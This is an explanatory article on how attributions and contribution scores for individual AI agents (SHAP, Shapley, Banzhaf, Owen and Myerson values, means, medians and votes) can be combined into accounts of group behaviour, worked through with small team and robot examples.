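# Combining explanations of individual agents into one account of group behaviour

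## What does it mean to explain a group through its members?

When several AI agents act together, the people who run or audit them often want to know what the group did and why. An agent here is any system that observes, chooses actions and affects a shared environment or result, such as a robot in a swarm, a trading program, or a language model that works on a task with other language models. The usual approach is to explain each agent separately and then combine the explanations by adding, averaging, ranking or summarising them. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of the available tools were developed for single models with fixed inputs and outputs. The combining step therefore needs its own rules.

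Correct explanations of every member can still leave the group unexplained. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), groups of 24 language-model agents played a naming game. In each round, two randomly drawn agents each picked a letter from a short list. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. An agent could see its own last five rounds, but its instructions didn't mention a wider population. In a version with only two letters, agents kept their letter 99.4% of the time after a match in the first round and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. So "it repeats what worked and drops what failed" correctly explains practically every agent in the group.

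That rule would lead us to expect the groups to agree on a single letter, as they did, but it doesn't explain why they settled on one of the two letters more often than the other, since it treats both alike. The agents' first picks showed no significant preference either. Ashery and colleagues found the bias only in the third round, when they compared agents whose memories were identical except that the two letters were swapped. After one particular pair of mismatches, agents chose the letter M 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped, they chose Q only 45.1% of the time. The bias is therefore in how single agents respond to histories that arise through play with other agents, and a test of one agent with an empty memory would miss it.

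*Agentic Microphysics* (2026), a manifesto on the safety of multi-agent AI, says that an explanation in such cases should trace how local exposures and responses build up into the collective pattern. Most methods in use only produce scores or summaries for the members and combine them.

### What there is to combine

People call three different things an explanation of an agent. One is a *feature attribution*, a score for how much one input moved one agent's output away from a reference value. In *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, Mi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained simulated prey that lost points when a predator touched them and got nothing for staying together, yet the prey formed herds. The researchers used SHAP, an attribution tool described below, and found that the position of the nearest predator had the strongest effect on how a prey agent turned. When they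 retrained the prey without information on relative positions, the coordination disappeared, so the attribution reflects more than a correlation.

Knowing that each prey "turns according to where the nearest predator is" is not enough to predict where the herd will end up. To find that out, Mi and colleagues also had to place a virtual prey at every point of the map and record which way the trained policy would turn it. The herd gathered along the line of points equally far from the two nearest predators (a Voronoi boundary). The preferred turn changes abruptly at this line, and prey that leave it soon come back.

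A *contribution score* measures how much one agent, or one of its actions, changed the *group outcome*, which is the single number or event being explained, such as a team reward or a market crash. Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, computed such scores for teams of agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). Their method supports statements like "on average, this player adds 0.6 to the team's reward". The average is taken over many episodes, and they acknowledge that the method can't explain a single episode or action.

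The remaining kind of explanation is verbal. It describes what an agent did or gives the agent's stated reasons for doing it, and either the agent or an outside tool can write it. MACIE (Weinberg, 2025) computes contribution scores and measures how much better the group does than its parts, then turns the numbers into a short narrative. Zhu and colleagues warn that a language model's stated rationale need not match the computation behind its output, so fluency is a poor guide to the quality of these explanations.

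These materials have no common unit. The attribution for a prey agent is an amount of turning, a contribution score is an amount of reward, and a stated reason has no unit. Zhu and colleagues imagine an observer who tries to diagnose a failed system with a map of the pixels that mattered to its vision, a list of the words its language model weighted most, and a log of its actions. The observer can't use these to weigh an error in vision against a bad choice of tool. Combining explanations of the same kind is much easier in practice, but it still requires several decisions.

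### Four choices behind an account of a group

A small team consists of a courier, A, and two lookouts, B and C. The team earns 12 if A and at least one lookout work, and otherwise it earns 0. One day all three work and the team earns 12. How much of that is due to each member?

To explain a group through its members, an analyst must first choose *what to score*. Here it is the earnings, but it could also be the delivery time or the risk of getting caught. The analyst must also choose a *baseline*, which stands in for any agent, action or input treated as absent. For a missing agent, Heuillet and colleagues tried doing nothing, acting at random and borrowing the actions of another trained agent. The choice of baseline can decide the whole result. If an idle courier replaces A, A looks indispensable. If the replacement is a spare courier who does the job equally well, the earnings don't change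 and the lookouts get all the credit.

An *aggregation rule* combines individual scores or statements into one group statement, for instance by a sum, a mean, a vote or a ranking. Somebody must also choose how to word the result. "A accounts for two thirds of the earnings", "A matters most" and "the team succeeded because of A" could all rest on the same three numbers, but a reader will draw a different conclusion from each.

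Two earlier frameworks describe most of the choices involved in such an explanation. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 methods for explaining single models differ only in how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they examine, and how they summarise each feature's influence. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to teams of language-model agents. In that framework, an agent's score depends on what the analyst does to the agent, how much weight each combination of agents gets, and the metric, so it is not a universal measure of importance. Neither framework includes reporting among the choices. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) gives some reason to add it. In the 3,735 human-AI interactions it studied, explanations raised analysts' confidence without improving their performance.

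### The Shapley value

The best-known way to compute contribution scores comes from cooperative game theory, the study of what groups of players can achieve together. A *coalition* is a subset of the agents that counts as present while the rest are set to the baseline. A *value function*, written v, gives the group outcome for every coalition. (In reinforcement learning, the term instead means the reward an agent can expect from a given situation.) With idle agents as the baseline, the courier team has v = 12 for the coalitions {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, B, C}, and v = 0 for the other five, including the empty one.

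The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the value that bears his name in 1953. In a later paper, Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. Put the agents in a random order, let them join one by one, and note how much the outcome rises when agent i joins. The average over all orders is the Shapley value of i:

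φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, |S| is the number of agents in S, and n is the number of agents in all. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Three agents can join in six orders:

| Joining order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 12 | 0 |
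| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| B, A, C | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 8 | 2 | 2 |

A gets 8, and each lookout gets 2. Shapley's paper describes an equivalent game in which one trader owns a right glove, two others own a left glove each, and gloves sell only in pairs. The traders get .667, .167 and .167 of the price, which are the courier team's scores divided by 12.

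The case for the Shapley value over other rules rests on four axioms. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) lists them as efficiency, symmetry, the null player axiom and additivity.

- **Efficiency:** the scores sum to the outcome of the full group.
- **Symmetry:** two agents who add the same amount to every coalition get the same score, as B and C do.
- **Null player:** an agent who adds nothing to any coalition gets 0. A third lookout who always sleeps would be one.
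- **Additivity:** if the outcome is the sum of two outcomes, each agent's score is the sum of its scores for the two.

Shapley originally listed three axioms, as Sobolev records in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* entry *Shapley value*, because his efficiency axiom already covered the null player condition.

Only one rule satisfies all four axioms, and the courier team shows why. Its value function is the sum of three simpler ones: 12 whenever A and B both work, plus 12 whenever A and C both work, minus 12 whenever all three work, because the first two parts would otherwise count the same delivery twice. Within each part, the agents it requires are interchangeable and any others are null players, so the first three axioms force an equal split among the required agents. A, B and C therefore get 6, 6 and 0 from the first part, 6, 0 and 6 from the second, and −4 each from the third. By additivity,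 their total shares are 8, 2 and 2.

Additivity is also the axiom critics like least. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) cite a game theory textbook that describes it as "not nearly so innocent" as the others, because the sum of two games has no very clear meaning. They also describe an alternative rule that drops additivity, gives null players nothing and divides the total equally among the others. Under this rule, the courier team's scores would be 4, 4 and 4. The rule still meets the other three axioms, so A's lead over the lookouts depends entirely on additivity.

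SHAP applies the same formula to the inputs of a model. In Lundberg and Lee (2017), *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the players are the input features and the outcome is the model's output for one case. The value of a set of features is the expected output when only those features are known, and the baseline is the expected output when none are known. The scores add up exactly to the difference between the baseline and the actual output. For example, in a linear model with independent inputs, an input with weight 2 that lies 3 above its average gets a score of 6. Exact scores are usually infeasible to compute for complex models, so SHAP relies on approximations. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) describes SHAP as the most widely known attribution tool, and reviews known flaws in its scores and a proposed correction. Applied to an agent,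 SHAP attributes that agent's choices to its input features. To get contribution scores for a team, the analyst has to make the agents the players.

### Why the scores can add up and still leave out how it happened

The scores always sum exactly to the outcome, so the match does not show that the explanation is complete. In every joining order, the value starts at that of the empty coalition and ends at that of the full group, so the increases must sum to the difference, whatever the values in between. This holds for any value function, even one that someone measured badly.

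Three people who work separately, with A earning 8, B earning 2 and C earning 2, have the same Shapley values as the courier team. Yet without A the separate workers lose 8 and the courier team loses all 12, while without B the separate workers lose 2 and the courier team loses nothing. An observer therefore can't tell from the scores which group is at work. The scores also fail a test of *faithfulness* if they are read as a forecast of what would happen if someone changed the courier team. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what happens when the system is changed. Some of the outcome belongs to agents jointly, and a list with one number per agent has to assign that part to individuals.

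Kumar and colleagues give a starker case, in which a model multiplies together independent inputs that each average zero. Every input then gets the same score, whatever its own value. With inputs of 100, 0.1 and 2, the output is 20 and each input gets 6.67. They suggest reading Shapley values as an answer to the contrastive question of why the model gave this output rather than the baseline. For the courier team, the question would be why 12 rather than 0, and 8, 2 and 2 is one way of dividing up the difference.

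The value function also leaves out the order of events. Suppose B saw a patrol and warned A, while C watched an empty street. The value function lists only what each coalition would earn, so B and C still get 2 each. Shapley noticed something similar in the glove market, where traders on the crowded side might withdraw some of their members to raise the price. The value, he wrote, "does not directly consider such details of process", though it measures the bargaining positions that make the tactic work.

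Zhu and colleagues go further and argue that the method cannot meaningfully assign credit in tightly coupled systems, where most coalitions fail or can't run at all. That seems too strong for the courier team, where five of the eight coalitions earn nothing but the scores are still a defensible way to divide 12. The objection has more force where a coalition can't run, because someone then has to assign it a value by convention. This is usually zero, which Lu and colleagues caution can confuse an agent's work on the task with its role in keeping the system running.

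The 24 agents in the naming game are copies of one model with the same instructions, and they are paired at random, so the axioms nearly determine their scores in advance. If the group outcome is how often the population ends up with the favoured letter, symmetry gives each agent one twenty-fourth of the difference from the baseline. These scores would add up exactly to that difference, but they wouldn't explain why that letter tends to win, which depends on the agents' third-round memories.

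## How can feature attributions from several agents be combined?

Feature attributions for a group of agents form a table, with a row for each input and a column for each agent. To say which input mattered most to the group, an analyst has to turn each row of the table into one number. Suppose three robots each choose a speed, and SHAP gives these scores for how far each input moved each robot's speed from its baseline, in centimetres per second:

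| Input | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour distance | +4 | −4 | −1 |
| Wall distance | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Battery | 0 | 0 | +5 |
| Total change in speed | +5 | −3 | +5 |

The analyst could take the mean of each row, the mean after dropping the signs, the root mean square (the square root of the average squared score) or the median. The analyst could also rank the inputs for each robot by the size of their scores and average the ranks, with the lowest average marking the most important input.

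| Rule | Neighbour distance | Wall distance | Battery | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | −0.33 | 1 | 1.67 | Battery |
| Mean absolute value | 3 | 1 | 1.67 | Neighbour distance |
| Root mean square | 3.32 | 1 | 2.89 | Neighbour distance |
| Median | −1 | 1 | 0 | Wall distance |
| Mean rank | 1.5 | 2.17 | 2.33 | Neighbour distance |

### What each rule measures

The signed mean measures how far an input pushed the robots' average speed, and in which direction. Battery comes first because it raised that average the most. Neighbour distance has a mean near zero because it sped up one robot about as much as it slowed down the other two combined. The three means add up to the average change in speed, 2.33.

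This rule is better for combining scores from several agents at one moment than for combining scores over a long run. Zhu and Apley (2025) point out in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* that SHAP scores averaged over all the training data sum to zero across the inputs, because the baseline is the average prediction over those data. In a linear model, each input's average score is zero, however much the model relies on that input.

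The mean absolute value measures how far an input moved the speeds in either direction. The scores no longer sum to the average change in speed; the three total 5.67, more than twice that change. They also don't show whether an input raises or lowers the speeds. *φ-Table* (2025) uses the measure only to select inputs for closer study, since an input can matter a lot without having a stable positive or negative effect.

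The root mean square gives large scores more weight than the mean absolute value does. Dibaeinia and Sinha (2023), in *CIMLA*, prefer it because it matches the usual measure of importance in a linear model with independent inputs, all rescaled to a variance of 1. In such a model, that measure is |w|, the absolute value of an input's weight. The input's SHAP score is w times its difference from its average, so the root mean square of the scores is exactly |w|. The mean absolute value also depends on the shape of the input's distribution. If w is 2, an input that always lies one standard deviation above or below its average scores 2 under both rules, but a normally distributed input scores 2 under the root mean square and about 1.6 under the mean absolute value.

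That argument is about one model and many cases, but it also holds for robots that share a linear policy and draw their readings from the same distribution. When the policies differ, squaring mostly gives more weight to the outlier. Battery's score rises from 56% to 87% of the score for neighbour distance, and Robot 3 accounts for all of it. Dibaeinia and Sinha's use of the rule may be more helpful for comparing agents. To find genes whose regulation differs in people with Alzheimer's disease, they trained one model on patients and another on controls, subtracted the two SHAP scores cell by cell, and took the root mean square of the differences. The same calculation on two agents would show how differently they use an input, even if their average scores are equal.

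The median describes a typical robot. Wall distance has the highest median because it is the only input that raised the speed of most robots, although neighbour distance has a negative median of the same size. One faulty or dishonest agent can't shift a median far, which is why Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026) use a median or a trimmed mean in *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment*. In federated learning, several institutions or devices train a shared model without pooling their data, and the same prediction can depend on different features in different places. But the median also hides the behaviour of an honest minority. Battery has a median of 0, even though it changed Robot 3's speed more than any other input changed any robot's speed. Wasif and colleagues themselves criticise earlier systems for suppressing minority behaviour when a central server combines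 explanations.

Their system also nudges each participant's explanations towards the consensus. This doesn't change the models that do the task, so the explanations can agree more closely without the models becoming more alike.

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, derive several of these rules by picking the explanation with the smallest total distance to the ones being combined. Squared distances give the mean, and absolute distances give the median. For rankings, the distance is the number of pairs of inputs that two rankings put in opposite order, which gives a voting method called the Kemeny–Young rule. For the three robots, this rule gives the order neighbour distance, wall distance, battery, as the mean ranks do. If the robots instead rank the inputs from most positive to most negative, both methods give wall distance, battery,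 neighbour distance, so the result of a vote still depends on whether direction counts.

Bhatt and colleagues also prove that the mean explanation's error is never larger than the average error of the individual explanations. They assume that all the explanations approximate the same correct one, which makes sense in their setting because several methods explain one model. But explanations of two robots can differ because the robots work differently. In an example from the same paper, one explanation gives the two inputs −1 and 0, and the other gives them 0 and 1, so the mean gives them −0.5 and 0.5. If these explanations came from two robots that each respond to one input, the mean would describe a robot that responds equally to both, which neither robot does.

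A safer option is to report only what holds for all good models, as Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) propose in *Partial Order in Chaos*. They trained five neural networks on artificial data in which two inputs play the same role. At the point they examined, four networks relied more on one of these inputs and the fifth relied more on the other. Averaging the scores and averaging the ranks both gave the same order as the four, although the fifth network was the second most accurate. Laberge and colleagues would instead leave the order of the two inputs open. They also drop any input whose sign differs between models. For the three robots, that leaves only the statement that wall distance raised every robot's speed. This is certainly true, but it explains very little about why Robot 3 sped up.

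### When the mean is exact

Laberge and colleagues note that it is hard to choose among such rules because attributions, unlike predictions, cannot be checked against right answers. Groups of agents are sometimes an exception, because when the agents' outputs feed into one group output, an analyst can explain that output directly and see whether the combined scores match.

Suppose the three robots carry a crate that moves at the mean of their chosen speeds, so F = (f₁ + f₂ + f₃) / 3. Because of additivity, the attribution of any input j is

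φⱼ(F) = ( φⱼ(f₁) + φⱼ(f₂) + φⱼ(f₃) ) / 3

and the signed mean is exactly right. Battery sped up the crate by 1.67, wall distance by 1, and neighbour distance slowed it by 0.33. The other rules give wrong answers to this particular question. The robots need a common baseline for the equation to hold. If each has its own battery, the three readings must also count as one input that is either known for all the robots or unknown for all of them.

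Additivity also applies to weighted means. If a controller gives Robots 1 and 2 a weight of 0.45 each and Robot 3 a weight of 0.1, wall distance still scores 1, but battery falls to 0.5 and neighbour distance to −0.1. Changing only the weights therefore moves wall distance into first place.

### Why the mean fails under a majority vote

Many groups vote instead of averaging. For example, suppose three agents each vote yes (1) or no (0). Agents 1 and 2 copy the input x₁, and Agent 3 copies x₂.

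| x₁ | x₂ | Votes | Share of yes votes | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

The decision always equals x₁, so if both inputs change from 0 to 1, a correct attribution gives x₁ all the credit. But x₁ gets a score of 1 from two agents and x₂ gets a score of 1 from the third, so averaging the scores gives x₁ two thirds of the credit and x₂ one third. This split is correct for the share of yes votes, which is the mean of the agents' outputs, but wrong for the decision.

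The median happens to be right in this case, with 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, but it fails if the three agents copy three different inputs. When all three inputs go from 0 to 1, each should get a third of the credit by symmetry. The mean gives this result, but the median is 0 for every input. Neither rule works for votes in general, because the right attribution depends on which agents vote together.

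Weighting each agent by its influence on the result seems a natural fix. Vote counts can't serve as the weights, because influence isn't always proportional to votes. If three agents hold 49, 49 and 2 votes and a decision needs more than 50, any two of them can carry it, so all three are equally powerful. Power indices measure this kind of influence, and *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles* (2026) calculates them for groups of models that choose the option with the most votes. The paper criticizes an earlier method for using a formula that didn't match the group's voting rule.

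Even a correct power index doesn't fix the average in the example. Each of the three agents has one vote and a Shapley value of one third, so x₂ still gets a third of the credit. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) presents a method that first divides the final output among the models that feed into it, then splits each model's share among that model's inputs in proportion to their scores. For the vote, this again gives two thirds and one third. Both calculations include cases in which Agents 1 and 2 disagree, which never happens because the two agents copy the same input.

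The method of Chen and colleagues does have a practical advantage, though, because companies can use it without showing each other their models. If a bank uses a credit score from another company's model, each can compute its own part of the explanation and pass on only the attribution scores. This could matter for agents that belong to different firms.

The reliable solution is to treat the whole group as one model and explain its vote. This can take a lot of computation. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) proved in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that exact SHAP scores can be computed efficiently for one decision tree, but that the problem is #P-hard for a majority vote of many trees, so nobody expects an efficient general method to exist. Several kinds of explanation become feasible if there are only a few trees, but a group of just two linear classifiers is already hard to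 explain. These are worst-case results for exact answers, so an analyst with a small panel of agents can still estimate the scores by changing inputs and recording the votes.

### Agents with different inputs, scales and baselines

All of this assumed that the entries in the table were comparable. Robots 1 and 2 score 0 for battery, which could mean their battery levels made no difference or that they have no battery sensor. If they have no sensor, the mean is 1.67 over all the robots and 5 over those that have one. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, had the same problem with words in documents. When they added up each word's scores, common words such as "the" ranked highest because they collected many small, noisy scores. When they divided by the number of occurrences, a word that appeared once and mattered once got the highest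 possible score. Their rule raises a word's score for being common among the influential words and lowers it for being common among the rest. With a handful of agents, it's easier to give both the average among agents that have the sensor and the number of those agents.

Scores are hard to compare when agents' outputs are on different scales, for example when one agent sets a speed and another sets a probability. Dibaeinia and Sinha rescale the quantity each model predicts to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 before training. They say this makes scores from separate models roughly comparable, though without a mathematical guarantee, and less comparable when some of the data are noisier than others. Wasif and colleagues instead drop the signs and divide each participant's scores by their total. Robot 1's scores become 80% neighbour distance and 20% wall distance. A robot with scores of 0.04,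 0.01 and 0 would get the same percentages, even though its inputs hardly affected it. Dividing by the total gives every agent equal weight, which is a poor choice if the aim is to find out what moved the group.

Different baselines can give agents with the same rule opposite scores. For example, two robots follow a linear rule that adds 2 to their speed for every extra metre of distance to the nearest neighbour, and both are now 5 metres from theirs. One usually works in a crowd, so its baseline is an average distance of 2 metres and its score is +6. The other usually works in the open, so its baseline is 8 metres and its score is −6. The signed mean is 0, even though both robots would respond in the same way to any change in distance.

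A common baseline makes the agents' attributions comparable, but the choice of baseline affects which features appear important. Chen and colleagues explained a model's prediction of whether a 74-year-old man would die within fifteen years. His age and sex mattered most when the baseline was the general population. When it was other older men, sex no longer mattered, age mattered less, and physical activity mattered much more. For a group of agents, a baseline pooled from all their readings compares each agent with the rest of the group, while a baseline from an agent's own history compares that agent with its usual circumstances.

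Combining attributions over time requires another set of weights. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) considers averaging an agent's attributions over all the situations it meets, weighted by how often each occurs. An emergency that lasts one step in a thousand then has almost no effect on the result. The paper mentions focusing on especially important situations as an alternative.

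### Inputs that score zero and still matter

Analysts often use the mean absolute SHAP score to decide which inputs they can ignore. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) showed in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that this is unsafe, because an input can score zero at every point in the data even when the output clearly depends on it.

Their example is a function on a ring of points, and a small version is easy to work out by hand. A patrol robot circles a building on a grid of sixteen squares. It visits eight squares equally often and never enters the corners or the middle. The table gives its steering output, with brackets marking the squares it never visits.

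| | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 4 | (−3) | 0 | 0 | (+3) |
| y = 3 | +1 | (0) | (0) | −1 |
| y = 2 | +1 | (0) | (0) | −1 |
| y = 1 | (−3) | 0 | 0 | (+3) |

On the patrol route, x alone determines the steering, yet its SHAP score is 0 on all eight squares. On the square x = 1, y = 2, for example, the output is +1, and the average output on the route is 0. If x becomes known first, SHAP fills in y with values from the rest of the route, so the average includes corner squares. The expected output is then (−3 + 1 + 1 − 3) / 4 = −1, so x contributes −1. If y becomes known first, the expected output is (1 + 0 + 0 − 1) / 4 = 0, and x then raises it to 1, so x contributes +1. SHAP averages these two contributions to 0 and attributes the whole output to y.

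This happens because SHAP evaluates the model on combinations of readings that never occur together. The robot's normal work doesn't show how it would respond to those combinations, and its outputs for them can hide its dependence on x.

To fix this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the scores, so that every value of x can appear with every value of y. In the grid, the shuffled data cover all sixteen squares, and the average absolute score of x rises from 0 to 0.5. They prove that if an input's average score is small on data shuffled this way, dropping the input changes the output only a little. The proof also covers KernelSHAP, the most popular way of estimating SHAP scores, however accurate its estimates are. But an input with a high score may still not matter. After shuffling, y also scores 0.5, although it makes no difference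 anywhere on the route.

Zhu and Apley would be wary of the shuffled data, because a model's behaviour far from its training data is unreliable. The usual alternative fills in missing inputs only with values that fit the known ones, but they show this can credit an input the model never uses. In their example, a linear model uses one of two inputs with correlation ρ, and the score is the average squared SHAP value. The used input scores 1 − 3ρ²/4 of its squared weight, and the unused input scores ρ²/4 of that same squared weight. At ρ = 0.9, these fractions are 0.39 and 0.20. Shuffling seems the better choice for deciding which inputs to discard, since it errs on the side of keeping them, but it's less suitable for ranking inputs by what they do in practice.

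The theorems of Bhattacharjee and colleagues concern one model and many data points. They apply directly to a swarm whose agents all run the same policy, because each agent at each moment is then another data point. If the policies differ, the analyst can run the test on each agent separately. An input that passes the test with a score of exactly zero for every agent can't affect a group output that depends only on the agents' outputs. Small but nonzero scores give less assurance, since a slight change in one agent can reverse a close vote.

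An average over agents is even weaker. If one agent in a thousand has a score of 5 and the others have 0, the group average is 0.005, and discarding the input on that basis will break that agent. A high score doesn't prove that an input matters to the group either, as the example of x₂ in the majority vote shows.

### From attributions to a group pattern

Agents that share a space also change each other's inputs. When one prey animal turns, its neighbours see something different a moment later, and no average of attributions includes this effect. Mi and colleagues therefore used SHAP only as a first step. They studied the herding prey described earlier and a task in which robots spread out to fill the shape of a star or the letter B.

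Mi and colleagues applied SHAP only to the prey, using observations from 50 prey over 500 time steps. The nearest predator's position was the top-ranked input for turning, but its horizontal and vertical components received different scores, even though the simulated space has no preferred direction. They attribute the difference to uneven data and to prey needing to turn differently depending on where a predator is, even at the same distance.

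To check whether the scores reflected causes, they retrained the prey with some inputs masked and tested the results with 20 random seeds. Prey that couldn't see their neighbours' orientation still lined up and formed groups, but prey that couldn't see relative positions did not coordinate. This is better evidence than the scores alone, but it supports a broader claim than the SHAP ranking does, about relative positions in general rather than the nearest predator. Retraining also creates a new policy, so it shows what prey need in order to learn to herd, which may differ from what the original prey used. Another test avoided this problem by using prey that were already trained. SHAP suggested that their acceleration hardly responded to their surroundings, so the researchers fixed it at its maximum, and the prey still formed compact groups.

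The second step is the Agent Response Map, which the researchers made with a virtual agent. The other agents can't see the virtual one, so it doesn't disturb them. For the prey, the map shows the turning command, which changes with position at a rate of about 40 near the line halfway between predators and less than 5 elsewhere. Prey on either side of the line turn in opposite directions, so a signed mean would largely cancel these turns, as it did with neighbour distance in the table. A mean absolute value would show that predators matter, but not where the herd forms.

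To test the map, the researchers measured how closely the trained prey kept to the line. Their distance from it settled at about 0.05 in the simulation's units, compared with about 0.10 for three well-known swarm models with hand-written rules. After a sudden push, the trained prey stayed within 0.15 of the line, while the prey in the other three models strayed further.

In the shape-filling task, the map instead shows the output of the critic, a network that estimates future reward. Values are highest at the empty centre of the shape at first, and the peak moves towards the edge as robots fill the middle. The critic doesn't choose the robots' movements, so this map shows where a robot would be better off. This is weaker evidence about where the robot will go than a map of the movement command.

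## How can a shared outcome be divided among agents?

Attributions and response maps show what an agent reacts to. Someone who has to pay, replace or retrain agents also needs to know how much each one added to the result. For the courier team, which earns 12 when the courier A and at least one of the lookouts B and C work, the Shapley value gives 8, 2 and 2. Four other rules start from the same earnings and give different answers:

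| Rule | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 8 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Leave-one-out | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Banzhaf | 9 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| Owen, with the lookouts as one unit | 6 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Myerson, if A talks only to B, and B to C | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 |

All five rules use the amount that an agent adds when it joins a coalition. They differ in which coalitions they consider and how much weight they give each one.

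### Leave-one-out and Banzhaf scores

The *leave-one-out score* is the change in the group outcome when one agent alone is set to the baseline. If N is the full group, it is

LOOᵢ = v(N) − v(N \ {i})

This is the right score for someone who is about to lose one agent and keep the others. A scores 12, and each lookout scores 0 because the other is still on watch. The two zeros don't mean that both lookouts can be dismissed, since losing both would lose the whole outcome. The Shapley value gives each lookout some credit because it includes the orders in which that lookout joins before the other.

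Leave-one-out scores satisfy symmetry, the null player axiom and additivity, but not efficiency. They sum to 12 in the table only by coincidence. If the job needed both A and B and there were no C, each would score 12, for a total of 24. If two agents could each do the whole job alone, both would score 0. Efficiency matters when someone wants to divide a real sum, such as a bonus or a bill for damages, but much less when the aim is to find a single point of failure.

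The Banzhaf value comes from the work of John Banzhaf, a lawyer who studied weighted voting in the 1960s. It is a plain average over all coalitions S that don't contain the agent:

Bᵢ = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

This score is the average amount an agent would add if a coin toss decided whether each other agent took part. A adds 12 to {B}, {C} and {B, C} and nothing to the empty coalition, so its score is 36 / 4 = 9. B adds 12 only to {A}, so its score is 12 / 4 = 3. The Shapley value instead gives each coalition size the same total weight. This raises the weight of the empty coalition, to which A adds nothing, from one quarter to one third, so A's score falls to 8. It lowers the weight of {A} from one quarter to one sixth, so B's score falls to 2.

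The Banzhaf value is also not efficient, since its scores sum to 15 rather than 12. Scaling them down to a total of 12 gives 7.2, 2.4 and 2.4, but the scaled rule no longer satisfies additivity. The unscaled Banzhaf value does satisfy 2-efficiency, which means that if two agents merge into one, the merged agent gets the sum of their scores. A single agent that did the work of both lookouts would get 6 under the Banzhaf value, the same as 3 + 3. It would also get 6 under the Shapley value, but there the separate lookouts get only 4 between them, so their owner could raise their credit by half by registering them as one agent. This is a concern with language models because a developer can often give the same work to one agent or split it between several.

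### When agents form units or can't all communicate

The game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed a version of the Shapley value for agents that belong to units, such as departments or companies. If there are m units and agent i's unit has u members, the Owen value is

Owᵢ = Σ Σ ( |H|! × (m − |H| − 1)! / m! ) × ( |T|! × (u − |T| − 1)! / u! ) × ( v(Q ∪ T ∪ {i}) − v(Q ∪ T) )

The first sum runs over every set H of other units, and Q contains all members of the units in H. The second sum runs over every set T of other agents in i's unit. In words, the agents join in a random order, but members of the same unit always join consecutively.

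Treating the lookouts as a unit rules out the two orders in which A arrives between them, and A adds 12 in both. In the remaining four orders, A adds 12 twice and each lookout adds 12 once, so the average contribution is 6 for A and 3 for each lookout. The Owen value suits an analyst who wants to divide an outcome between units first and then within them.

The Owen value keeps efficiency, additivity and the null player axiom but gives up symmetry between agents in different units. If A and B form a unit and C stands alone, A scores 9, B scores 3 and C scores 0, even though B and C do the same job. Whoever draws the unit boundaries therefore decides part of the credit, so the boundaries should reflect something real about the team.

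The Myerson value, which Roger Myerson introduced in 1977, is for agents that can cooperate only if messages can pass between them. It needs a graph g of who can talk to whom. The worth of a coalition becomes the sum of what its connected parts K earn separately, and the Myerson value is the Shapley value φ of this new game:

v_g(S) = Σ v(K)

Myᵢ = φᵢ(v_g)

Suppose A talks only to B, and B talks to C. A and C can't reach each other without B, so {A, C} is now worth v({A}) + v({C}) = 0 instead of 12. Only coalitions that contain both A and B still earn anything, so A and B share the 12 equally and C gets nothing.

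*GStarX* (2022), a paper on explaining neural networks that process graphs, describes the Myerson value as the only rule that satisfies both component efficiency and fairness. Component efficiency means that the scores in each connected group add up to what that group earns. Fairness means that a new link changes the scores of the two agents it joins by the same amount. If A and C get a direct link, the scores return to 8, 2 and 2. A and C each gain 2, while B loses 4 because it is no longer the only channel between them.

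Symmetry fails here too, since B and C have the same abilities but different positions. The null player axiom also fails. If A and C could earn 12 together but only B could carry their messages, B would get 4 without doing any of the task itself. That share seems right for a team that depends on its messenger, but it would mislead in a comparison of skill.

*GStarX* recommends the Myerson value over the Shapley value whenever a game has a communication structure. This is less convincing when an analyst can rerun the team. If A and C run without B and can't hear each other, the measured value of {A, C} is already 0, and the ordinary Shapley value is also 6, 6 and 0. The Myerson value still saves runs, because the analyst only has to measure connected coalitions.

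### The cost of running every coalition

A group of n agents has 2ⁿ coalitions, which is 1,024 for ten agents and more than a million for twenty. If chance affects the outcome, each coalition needs many runs. Leave-one-out scores need only n + 1 coalitions.

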